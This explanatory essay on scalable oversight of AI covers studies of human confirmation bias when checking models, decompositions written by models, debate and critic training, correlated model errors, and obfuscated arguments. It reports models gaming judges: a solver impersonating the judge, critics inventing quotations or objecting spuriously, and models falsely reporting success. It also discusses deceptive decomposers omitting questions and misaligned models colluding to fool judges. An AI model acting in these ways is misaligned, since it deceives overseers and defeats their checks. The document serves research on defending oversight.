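Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the wider tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied how such biases affect people who check a model that has more knowledge than they do.

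They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For each question, participants did the following:

1. They estimated how likely each answer was, without help.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and estimated again. They knew that its answers were right most of the time, but not always.
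3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools.
4. They gave a final estimate.

With each answer, half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate that answer. The questions were in effect a small decomposition of the checking task, written by the model whose answer was being checked.

The research questions gave no overall advantage:

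| Measure | With research questions | Without them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Final log-odds of the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Rise in log-odds from first to final estimate | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so 1.15 corresponds to about 76% and 1.31 to about 79%. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the research questions had no effect. Scores varied so little within each group that a true gain of more than about one percentage point is unlikely.

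GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a person who accepted every answer would have scored slightly higher than either group. Among the first 67 participants, those with research questions did significantly worse on all three measures, but there was no difference among the remaining 39. In a more detailed analysis of everyone's estimates, the odds people gave to the correct answer roughly tripled from start to finish, and the increase was about 15% smaller with the research questions.

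After doing their research, participants in both groups trusted GPT-4's answer more, even when it was wrong. The research had some value, because the odds they gave the answer grew about twice as much when it was right. But the research questions made people slower to accept right answers and no better at resisting wrong ones.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds nothing against an answer. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should rise to about 80%, and someone who finds one should drop to about 33%. Averaged over all wrong answers, confidence should fall to about 66%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to support or too little to contradiction.

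In their written explanations, many participants treated the lack of a contradiction as confirmation, and one concluded that GPT-4 had to be right because nothing disputed its answer. Experts later reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong. Every set had at least one question likely to point a non-expert in the right direction, but on average only 39% of the questions were likely to do so, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A participant working through the list could easily spend the 20 minutes on questions unlikely to help.

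GPT-4 was not trying to deceive anyone, so the study can't show how well people would judge answers from a model that was. A deceptive model could leave out useful research questions and keep the ones whose answers support its conclusion. The study also had no group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't show how much seeing the answer contributed to the rise in confidence. The participants were non-experts judging whole answers to hard questions, whereas a good decomposition should produce leaves that are easier to judge. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple aids they tested and say that their results are little evidence about stronger methods, such as debate over several rounds.

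### When deferring looks like checking

An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had seemed more encouraging. People who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 attempts at factual multiple-choice questions from that experiment. Participants who answered correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and those who sent none did best. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full and so could not answer from memory.

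Recchia and colleagues propose that many people answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects an error. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the rest, together they score 79%. But if the model is right on 99% of the rest, the person's knowledge adds only 0.3 percentage points, and the person is no better at finding the remaining mistakes. The link with longer conversations doesn't prove this explanation, since people may have needed more messages for harder questions.

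To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people and difficult questions from the same four fields. One group chatted freely with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time when asked directly, and then answered 69% of the questions correctly. Another group first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, and scored 73%, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved.

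The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports an unplanned analysis in which people who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. These participants moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the arguments may have made them more sceptical without making them much better at judging when to be sceptical.

In open consultancy, a person reads a model's preferred answer and decides whether to accept it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people judging a leading model did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy.

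### Working through a model's subtasks

Two studies from 2026 gave people decompositions that a model had written for each question. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. It flagged the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, and people had to answer those. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

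The researchers compared this with unaided people on 122 questions about which the model was unsure. Taking the majority answer on each question, unaided people were right 35.2% of the time and the procedure 29.5%. The effect depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Number | People alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Understanding a long story | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
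| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Spotting suspicious behaviour by an AI | 17 | 52.9% | 0% |

The subtasks helped when a question separated into independent searches. They failed completely on suspicious behaviour because the model never wrote a subtask about it. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model's ten subtasks for that transcript were about weeds, plants and cats.

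People answered only 20% of the subtasks, and the model decided which ones. An overseer who copied this approach to save time, checking only the subtasks that the model is unsure about, could miss errors. On some science questions, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask and still reached a wrong answer. On the questions about suspicious behaviour, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

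Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a much larger study, with 416 people and 3,957 questions on subjects such as deception, bias and unsafe actions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the subtasks and filled in an answer wherever its repeated attempts agreed. People could edit those answers and had to supply the missing ones. Three people worked on each question, and the study used their most common answer.

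With the subtasks, people's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall. It rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini got right by itself, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong. People therefore lost about two fifths of their ability to correct the model, which an overseer needs most when the decomposer is untrusted. On detailed plans for household robots, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help and 84.9% with the subtasks.

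One question asked which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. All three unaided people chose correctly. Gemini's subtasks asked which reply was more empathetic, whether the two shared the same template text, and which was better overall. Its pre-filled answers favoured the wrong reply, and all three people who saw them chose that one. The replies did share some text, but this had no effect on the conclusion. Shi and colleagues say each step restated the model's own preference. In another case, Gemini could identify a Danish film director by itself, but three people who started from different pre-filled facts arrived at three different wrong names.

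These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Shi and colleagues recruited people separately for each condition and can't show that the assignment was random. Gemini also wrote the subtasks without web search, although it could search when it answered some of the same questions alone. And it often left people very little to do, filling in 96% of the subtask answers on questions about different cultures.

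Xu and colleagues did not find the same loss of corrections. On questions that their model got wrong, individual accuracy was 19.3% without help and 20.5% with subtasks. They suggest that people relied less on the model because its answers were hidden, but they also describe an interface that displayed an answer for each subtask. Their sample was much smaller, and the model combined the answers instead of the people. The two studies don't show whether a decomposition with blank answers would preserve people's ability to correct a model.

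### Leaves that remain a matter of judgement

Better research habits would help with questions that have clear answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* focuses on fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some are easy. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't define what one looks like. The difficult ones are those where people's judgement is consistently wrong in the same direction.

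Splitting a task can turn one fuzzy question into several smaller ones that are still fuzzy. In the hospital's tree, answering "Were the trial patients similar to the hospital's own?" takes judgment, even though it looks like a factual leaf. A person can compare the two groups' ages from a table, but has to judge which differences matter for this drug.

The paper's historical example is the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Later experiments and theory corrected this belief. Scientists can often correct a shared misjudgement this way, but a hospital that switches drugs or a developer that releases a dangerous AI system may discover the mistake only through the harm it causes.

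Training for approval makes such mistakes harder to find, even if the model is not deceptive. Suppose a model's work contains 80 arithmetic slips, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 misjudgements of relevance, of which they catch 20%. They catch 76 of the 100 mistakes. If training reduces each kind of mistake by the percentage that reviewers catch, the next batch of work will contain 8 slips and 16 misjudgements. Reviewers will catch only about 10 of these 24.

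The work has improved, and the number of undetected mistakes has fallen from 24 to about 14. But reviewers who still believe they catch three quarters of all mistakes will find 10 and conclude that they missed only about three. The number of undetected mistakes could also rise if such mistakes make the work more persuasive, because training would then reward them, as it rewarded the drug tree with the missing question.

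The paper gives other reasons why reviewers may miss a model's errors. A model may make mistakes that no person would. For example, it might choose a file name that reveals to the model under test that the test is for scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. Models can also rely on arguments that no person can follow, or produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

These are mostly arguments about what training is likely to do, not measurements of where errors end up. The paper cites tests in which leading models cheated or falsely reported success on impossible coding tasks, but it says that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. The experiment on models that learned to convince human evaluators would be more direct evidence, but its training setup was unsound.

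### Ten results and one assumption

The other danger is that many leaves can be wrong for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical case in which ten research papers each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. Treated as independent evidence, they make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, they may all be misleading. The paper gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect can be.

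Suppose each result is certain to appear if a system is safe and has a 50% chance of appearing if it is not. One result then doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the ten results are independent, they multiply the odds by 2^10, so someone who began with even odds ends up at 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the results appear whether or not the system is safe. The chance of seeing all ten from an unsafe system is then

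0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

A safe system still produces them with certainty, so the odds are 1 / 0.101, or about 10 to 1. Adding more results of the same kind barely helps:

| Number of results | Odds of safety if independent | Odds of safety with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million to 1 | 10.0 to 1 |

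Testing the assumption is far more useful. If a good test reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the original ten results would give odds of about 91 to 1.

A decomposition can make it very hard to notice an assumption that its parts share. Suppose ten trials found no liver damage from the hospital's new drug, and all of them used the same blood test. The model writes one leaf for each trial, and ten people each confirm that one trial reported no damage. Each person sees the blood test once and recognises it as a standard method. The committee that combines the answers sees ten separate findings. Nobody has been asked whether the test can detect the kind of damage this drug might cause.

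The model may have included every trial and reported each one accurately. This omission differs from the missing question about other medicines because every listed leaf addresses the right danger, and the list seems long enough to make up for the weakness of any single trial.

Asking each person to allow for the assumption does not solve the problem. In the numerical example, a person who knows about the 10% risk would correctly report that one result favours safety by 1.8 to 1. Multiplying ten such reports gives about 395 to 1, which is nearly 40 times too high. Each report is right, and the error comes entirely from combining them as if they were independent. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that are related in this way. Debate, for instance, usually treats an argument as a deduction,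 in which true parts guarantee a true conclusion.

### Remedies for shared errors

Probability theory provides an exact correction, which is to condition each answer on the earlier ones. Let r1 to r10 be the ten results. The chance that an unsafe system produces all of them is

P(r1 | unsafe) × P(r2 | r1, unsafe) × … × P(r10 | r1, …, r9, unsafe).

In the example, the first three factors are about 0.55, 0.59 and 0.65, and the tenth is 0.99. If the system is unsafe, nine reassuring results in a row strongly suggest that the assumption is false, so a tenth is almost certain and adds almost no evidence. The ten factors multiply to 0.101, which gives the correct odds of about 10 to 1.

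With this method, whoever judges the tenth leaf has to read the other nine results, and in a large tree there could be thousands to read. This gives up the isolation that factored cognition relies on. The judge also has to decide how surprising this result would be if the drug were harmful and nine earlier trials had found nothing, which is harder than deciding whether a trial found liver damage. Someone who never thinks of the blood test will answer 0.5 each time and get 1,024 to 1 again. Confirmation bias could make this worse, since nine favourable results may discourage people from looking for a reason to doubt the tenth.

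Another approach is to make the assumption its own leaf. A Bayesian belief network does this with a diagram that connects each finding to whatever it depends on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that specialists already propose such networks for safety assessments. Once the diagram includes "the blood test detects this kind of damage", the calculation is straightforward.

Finding the assumptions to include is difficult. Comparing results two at a time will reveal that two trials used the same test, but some dependencies appear only in larger groups. If two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the tosses matched, any two of the three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also change. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it could not do so becomes unreliable at the same time.

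The paper also suggests reducing the amount of evidence people have to combine. A model could replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. The studies would be scored on how well a second model could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would have less to read and fewer connections to consider. But studies that reproduced ten mistaken conclusions would also score well, so the method makes a shared assumption easier to notice but doesn't reward the model for questioning it. Asking a model to pick out the most important existing papers instead would make the overseer dependent on its choice.

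The paper also suggests the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of one another's views and then revise their own. This can correct individual errors and reduce the influence of a confident speaker, but it can't correct an error that all the experts share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that such improvements to human judgement will be useful but insufficient.

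Replacing people with models brings related problems. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found confirmation bias in eleven language models, though less of it in recent ones that reason at greater length. Models also tend to fail on the same questions. Shi and colleagues measured how closely right and wrong answers coincided, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), and found 0.60 between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.41 between the models and unaided people.

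On 12.7% of the questions that Shi and colleagues used, unaided people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet alone. But the tested rules for choosing between people and models, most of which relied on their stated or estimated confidence, captured almost none of this gain on average.

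Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for a judgement before showing them a model's advice, or showing them the evidence without the model's verdict. An earlier fact-checking study that they cite found that people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its conclusion. If a hospital asked each person for a judgement both before and after showing them the whole tree, it could apply both ideas by hiding the model's answers to the leaves the first time. It would also need someone to read all the leaves and look for a shared assumption, because a person who judges only one leaf can't find it.

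## Critics and second decompositions as checks

A second model may mention the blood thinner even if nobody on the hospital's committee knows about it. The committee can ask it to criticize the first model's tree or to write its own. Either check is weak if the second model misses the same things as the first or has the same aims.

### How a critic earns its reward

A critic is a second model rewarded for finding faults in the first model's work. In the hospital, the procedure could go like this:

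1. The decomposer writes the tree, answers the leaves and recommends the new drug.
2. The critic reads the whole tree and makes one objection. It either names a false leaf, or names a missing question along with an answer that would reverse the recommendation.
3. The decomposer may reply.
4. The committee reads the objection, the reply and the evidence, and decides whether the objection stands.

The committee then has to settle only one specific claim, such as "the new drug causes bleeding in patients who take this blood thinner". *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses a similar rule to rank models on problems that people can't assess as a whole. Judges decide only whether a particular falsifiable claim is true, so good style should sway them less. Unlike the second expert in Ought's film-review experiment, this critic can also describe an omission in its own words.

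In the simplest reward scheme, the critic receives 1 − r when the decomposer receives r. The critic then gains nothing by accepting a tree as sound, so it learns to object to everything. A penalty for failed objections would discourage this. If a successful objection earns one point and a failed one loses a quarter of a point, objecting raises the critic's expected reward only when the chance of success is above 20%. But an objection succeeds by convincing the committee, and the chance of that may be high even when the objection is false.

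### A critic that picks parts at random

A critic can help even if it doesn't know which part of a decomposition is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one model splits a claim into parts and gives an answer for each. The critic can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, or pick one part to debate further. The model then splits that part in the same way, and this repeats until a person judges the last part.

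Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field support it, and the decomposer says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the decomposer has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks a paper at random from the two thirds reported as supportive has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a misreported one. If the decomposer says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and a critic picking at random might have only a 1/50 chance of finding it. The critic can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the decomposer loses.

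For other ways of joining answers, Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, and show how to choose parts so that the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance of reaching a false leaf is at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the chance is at least one in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would expose a false claim with 95% probability. By comparison, if each claim splits into 99 parts, the full tree has almost a million leaves.

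This guarantee doesn't cover a missing question. Li and colleagues assume that correct answers to the parts give the correct answer to the whole, and that people can easily verify this. A tree without the interaction question violates that assumption, and neither of the critic's moves would reveal the omission. The rule can also penalise an honest decomposer. If any one bad answer in the hospital's six-leaf tree would rule out the drug, ρ is 6, and a limit of 4 would reject the tree even if all six answers were right.

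### Training with a critic under a weak judge

Most experiments with critics have tested them on whole answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's errors instead of doing its task well. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its work and stayed fixed during training. The judge solved about 67% of the problems itself, and the trained model soon exceeded that accuracy.

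In the basic debate, the solver wrote a solution and the critic wrote a critique of it. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the critique, but neither side's private reasoning. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles.

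| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. It raised peak accuracy only slightly, but its more important effect was to keep accuracy near that peak as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability could be very useful.

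Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The critic prevented much of this, but it raised trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problems along with real gaps in the solutions. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured objecting.

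With no limit on the length of its arguments, the critic won almost every debate by being verbose. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also left less room to explain a subtle error. After the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solutions. Letting the solver reply raised the weaker judge's accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply, but the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

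In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not it is right. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the solver's answers improve.

The July 2026 study by Wells and colleagues supports this distinction. Kenton and colleagues report that debate training on mathematics made the solver, Qwen3-30B-A3B, more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Qwen could already solve most of the easier problems, and the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which may have affected the result. In an early run, the critic condemned almost every solution in emotive language. When it had two turns, it called the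 solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy kept rising even as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

A critic can cause many correct solutions to be rejected and still be useful in training, because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct solutions and from 60% to 5% for wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn more on average, so the solver still learns to produce them. But the same procedure would be of little use to a hospital committee deciding whether to accept one particular decomposition, because it rejects 70% of sound ones.

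### When the judge benefits

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how critics affect verdicts, without any training. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debates, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

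The scores below are macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to how well the judge classifies right answers and wrong ones. The last column shows how often, in a review of correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising the arguments.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Score without critic | Score with critic | Judge checked, without and with critic |
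|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had the critic's arguments to read. These two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger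 Qwen pair fell by about half, to 7.3 points.

Even the successful judges may have followed the critic more than they checked it. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), reports that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of the drop. The update also adds mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw just the solution, 0.682 after hearing only the solver's arguments, and 0.746 with a critic. In this case, the critic mostly undid the harm from one-sided persuasion.

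It is also unclear whether developers need to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic on 28 programming, puzzle and Lean tasks. The group generated many solutions and selected those the judge rated highest, instead of training the model. On the programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing its most effective critiques made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic. The results may differ because a solver in training can develop tricks that a fixed critic has never seen, while selection only chooses among answers the solver already gives.

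### From whole answers to decompositions

Some of these lessons should apply to decompositions. A critic of the hospital's tree would presumably have to be better than the committee at finding faults, and the committee would have to read the prescribing information instead of taking the critic's word. Rewarding the critic for winning would also encourage it to list trivial missing questions, such as what colour the tablets are. The committee could limit this by counting a missing question only if its answer would change the recommendation.

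The accuracy gains are harder to carry over to decompositions. A judge can test a claimed error in a program by running the program on an example, but can't calculate which facts a drug decision needs. Kenton and colleagues' judge also ruled only on final answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning could win. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might turn a vague judgement into smaller claims that a judge can assess more reliably, but say their experiments don't establish this. Arcadia Alignment lists recursive splitting as future work.

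Direct tests of critics on decompositions are scarce, and the nearest experiments use other kinds of checks. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), an agent split 20 mathematics problems into parts, solved them and checked them with software. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of the problems in three runs, while a model without this procedure solved all 20 each time. The quality of the split largely determined the result, and checking the parts did not fix a poor split. In an experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues also got worse results when they asked their solver to write numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly.

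Models write better decompositions when the question itself lists what an answer needs. *FineVerify* (2026) splits complicated search questions into separate requirements. Reviewers found that GPT-5-mini had preserved the requirements in all 30 decompositions they examined, and Gemini 3 Flash in 29 of 30. Wrong answers still passed 43.3% of the individual checks with GPT-5-mini and 80.7% with Gemini, so a committee that counted how many leaves passed could easily accept a wrong answer.

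In formal mathematics, a program can test the joining step directly. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposes lemmas for a theorem in the proof language Rocq. Before anyone proves the lemmas, the Rocq checker tests whether the theorem follows from them. If the model has left out a necessary lemma, the test fails. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) uses similar rules, which are meant to ensure that each part of a mathematics problem is relevant and easier than the whole. It reports that 21.6% of the decompositions produced by less formal methods did not satisfy these rules.

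A hospital has no such program, so the critic has to notice the gap itself. Models are poor at this, and Fu and colleagues found that they do worse when fewer things are missing, which is a problem for a committee if a model has removed a single question. Fox and colleagues got better results by listing the necessary facts first. Here, that would mean asking the second model for its own tree.

### A second decomposition

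The second model receives the hospital's question and the same documents, but not the first tree. It writes and answers its own tree, and then the committee matches the subquestions by meaning, perhaps with a third model's help. If both trees include a question about recovery rates but give different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and the committee can check the trial report. If only one tree includes a question about other medicines, the committee considers whether the answer could change the decision. Two sound trees can divide the subject differently, so most unmatched subquestions will probably be harmless.

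The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many important questions both trees missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one tree has six important questions, the other has eight, and four appear in both. If the models found their questions independently, the estimated total is 6 × 8 / 4 = 12. Together the trees contain ten different questions, so about two are missing from both.

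This estimate is too low when the models miss the same questions. Suppose there are 12 important questions, eight well known and four obscure. If both models list exactly the eight well-known ones, the formula gives 8 × 8 / 8 = 8, so nothing appears to be missing. The committee would see two trees in perfect agreement, though both omit the blood thinner.

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested how much a review by a different model adds. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, some of which were missing functions. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than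 a different one. A cheaper model from another company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

Even models from different companies often fail on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ̄, the equivalent number of independent judges is

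n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄).

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, while ten smaller judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but doesn't necessarily improve its verdicts. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. The panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. For the hospital, a weak second model might be independent of the first but lack knowledge of blood thinners.

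Shared errors can also affect the comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate less accurate models, especially ones from the same company or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A third model that matches the two trees could likewise label the interaction question unimportant if it shares the first model's mistake.

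Deceptive models might also cooperate with each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool a judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before models are that misaligned, so that each side learns to win. Two copies of a deceptive decomposer could also omit the same question without communicating, if both are trying to get the committee to approve the drug.

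### Combining fallible copies

Paul Christiano proposed two ways to build a dependable system from copies of a model that sometimes fail. **Reliability amplification** deals with random failures. Small chances of failure add up over a large tree of subtasks, so he suggested having three copies do each piece of work, discuss it and propose an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

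If each of the three copies fails independently with probability ε, at least two fail with probability of about 3ε², as with three people judging the same leaf. That is the best case, because the two good copies also have to recognise each other's work. Three honest copies might write different but equally good trees for the hospital, leaving no majority. Voting doesn't help if the copies can't tell a good tree from a bad one. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could also write a tree whose flaw they can't see.

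Voting also fails if the same input misleads every copy. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls such an input an attack and gives the example of a clever argument that persuades a person to sabotage a shared project. Ten copies of that person shown the same argument would all sabotage the project. Shared training can cause the same failure without an attack, since ten copies of a model that has learned to leave out drug interactions will all leave them out.

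**Security amplification** aims to make a group harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano proposes splitting each input into pieces so small that no member sees enough of it to be misled. He defines the complexity of a query Q as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person picking queries at random would pick Q. If every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one member, no member receives a complete attack. "When did this happen?" is simple by this measure because it could come from thousands of larger questions and reveals little about any of them.

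Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random queries would contain no attack on a careful person, but not 10^30. Splitting every task also gives up some abilities. Nobody can translate a sentence well without seeing all of it, so the group might have to translate with a dictionary. A group can also behave badly even if all its members mean well. One might work out what a user wants and another which action best achieves it, and together they could produce a plan that neither would have approved. Christiano later concluded that the splitting method first proposed could not work on its own.

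An untrusted decomposer makes this protection much weaker. Christiano's scheme relies on cooperative members to break up a dangerous input, so an attacker has little control over what each of them reads. An attacker that writes the decomposition chooses every piece they read. The committee could have another model split the question again, but that model would have to read the question and the documents in full, and anything in them that misled the first model could also mislead the second.

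## Errors that neither side can locate

The argument for checking the parts also assumes that the checking will reach any wrong answer. In a large tree, a critic or an opposing debater has to lead the overseer to the false leaf. If two debaters are copies of one model, each can locate any error that the other can. But a dishonest debater can write an argument that must contain an error somewhere, even though neither debater can locate it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called such an argument obfuscated, but they had no solution.

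### What makes an argument obfuscated

By their definition, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and the argument has three properties:

- A small number of false steps make it invalid.
- It is so large that no simple way of searching it is likely to find one of them.
- Neither debater knows which steps are false, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

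An honest argument can look much the same. Both debaters know its conclusion is right, but the argument is long and a few errors would ruin it. A dishonest opponent says it must contain some errors but can't say where. The problem therefore arises only if the honest debater also can't convince the judge that an opponent would have found any flaw in its argument. If the debater could, the judge could trust such arguments whenever nobody found a flaw.

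The hospital's tree that omits the question about other medicines is not obfuscated, because anyone who thinks of blood thinners can say what is wrong with it, even though all its leaves are true. A tree with an invented recovery rate isn't obfuscated either, because the model that invented the figure can identify the false leaf, and so could a copy of it.

Suppose instead that the model uses 200 claims about how the body absorbs and breaks down the two drugs to argue that the new drug is safe to take with the blood thinner. A critic has seen records from another country in which patients who took both drugs bled more often. The critic knows that the conclusion is wrong, but the records don't show which of the 200 claims is false.

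Under the usual rules of debate, a debater who can't point to a flaw loses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. In an interview with Filan, Barnes said a forced draw is as worrying as a dishonest win, because debates that always end in draws are unusable.

### A composite number "shown" to be prime

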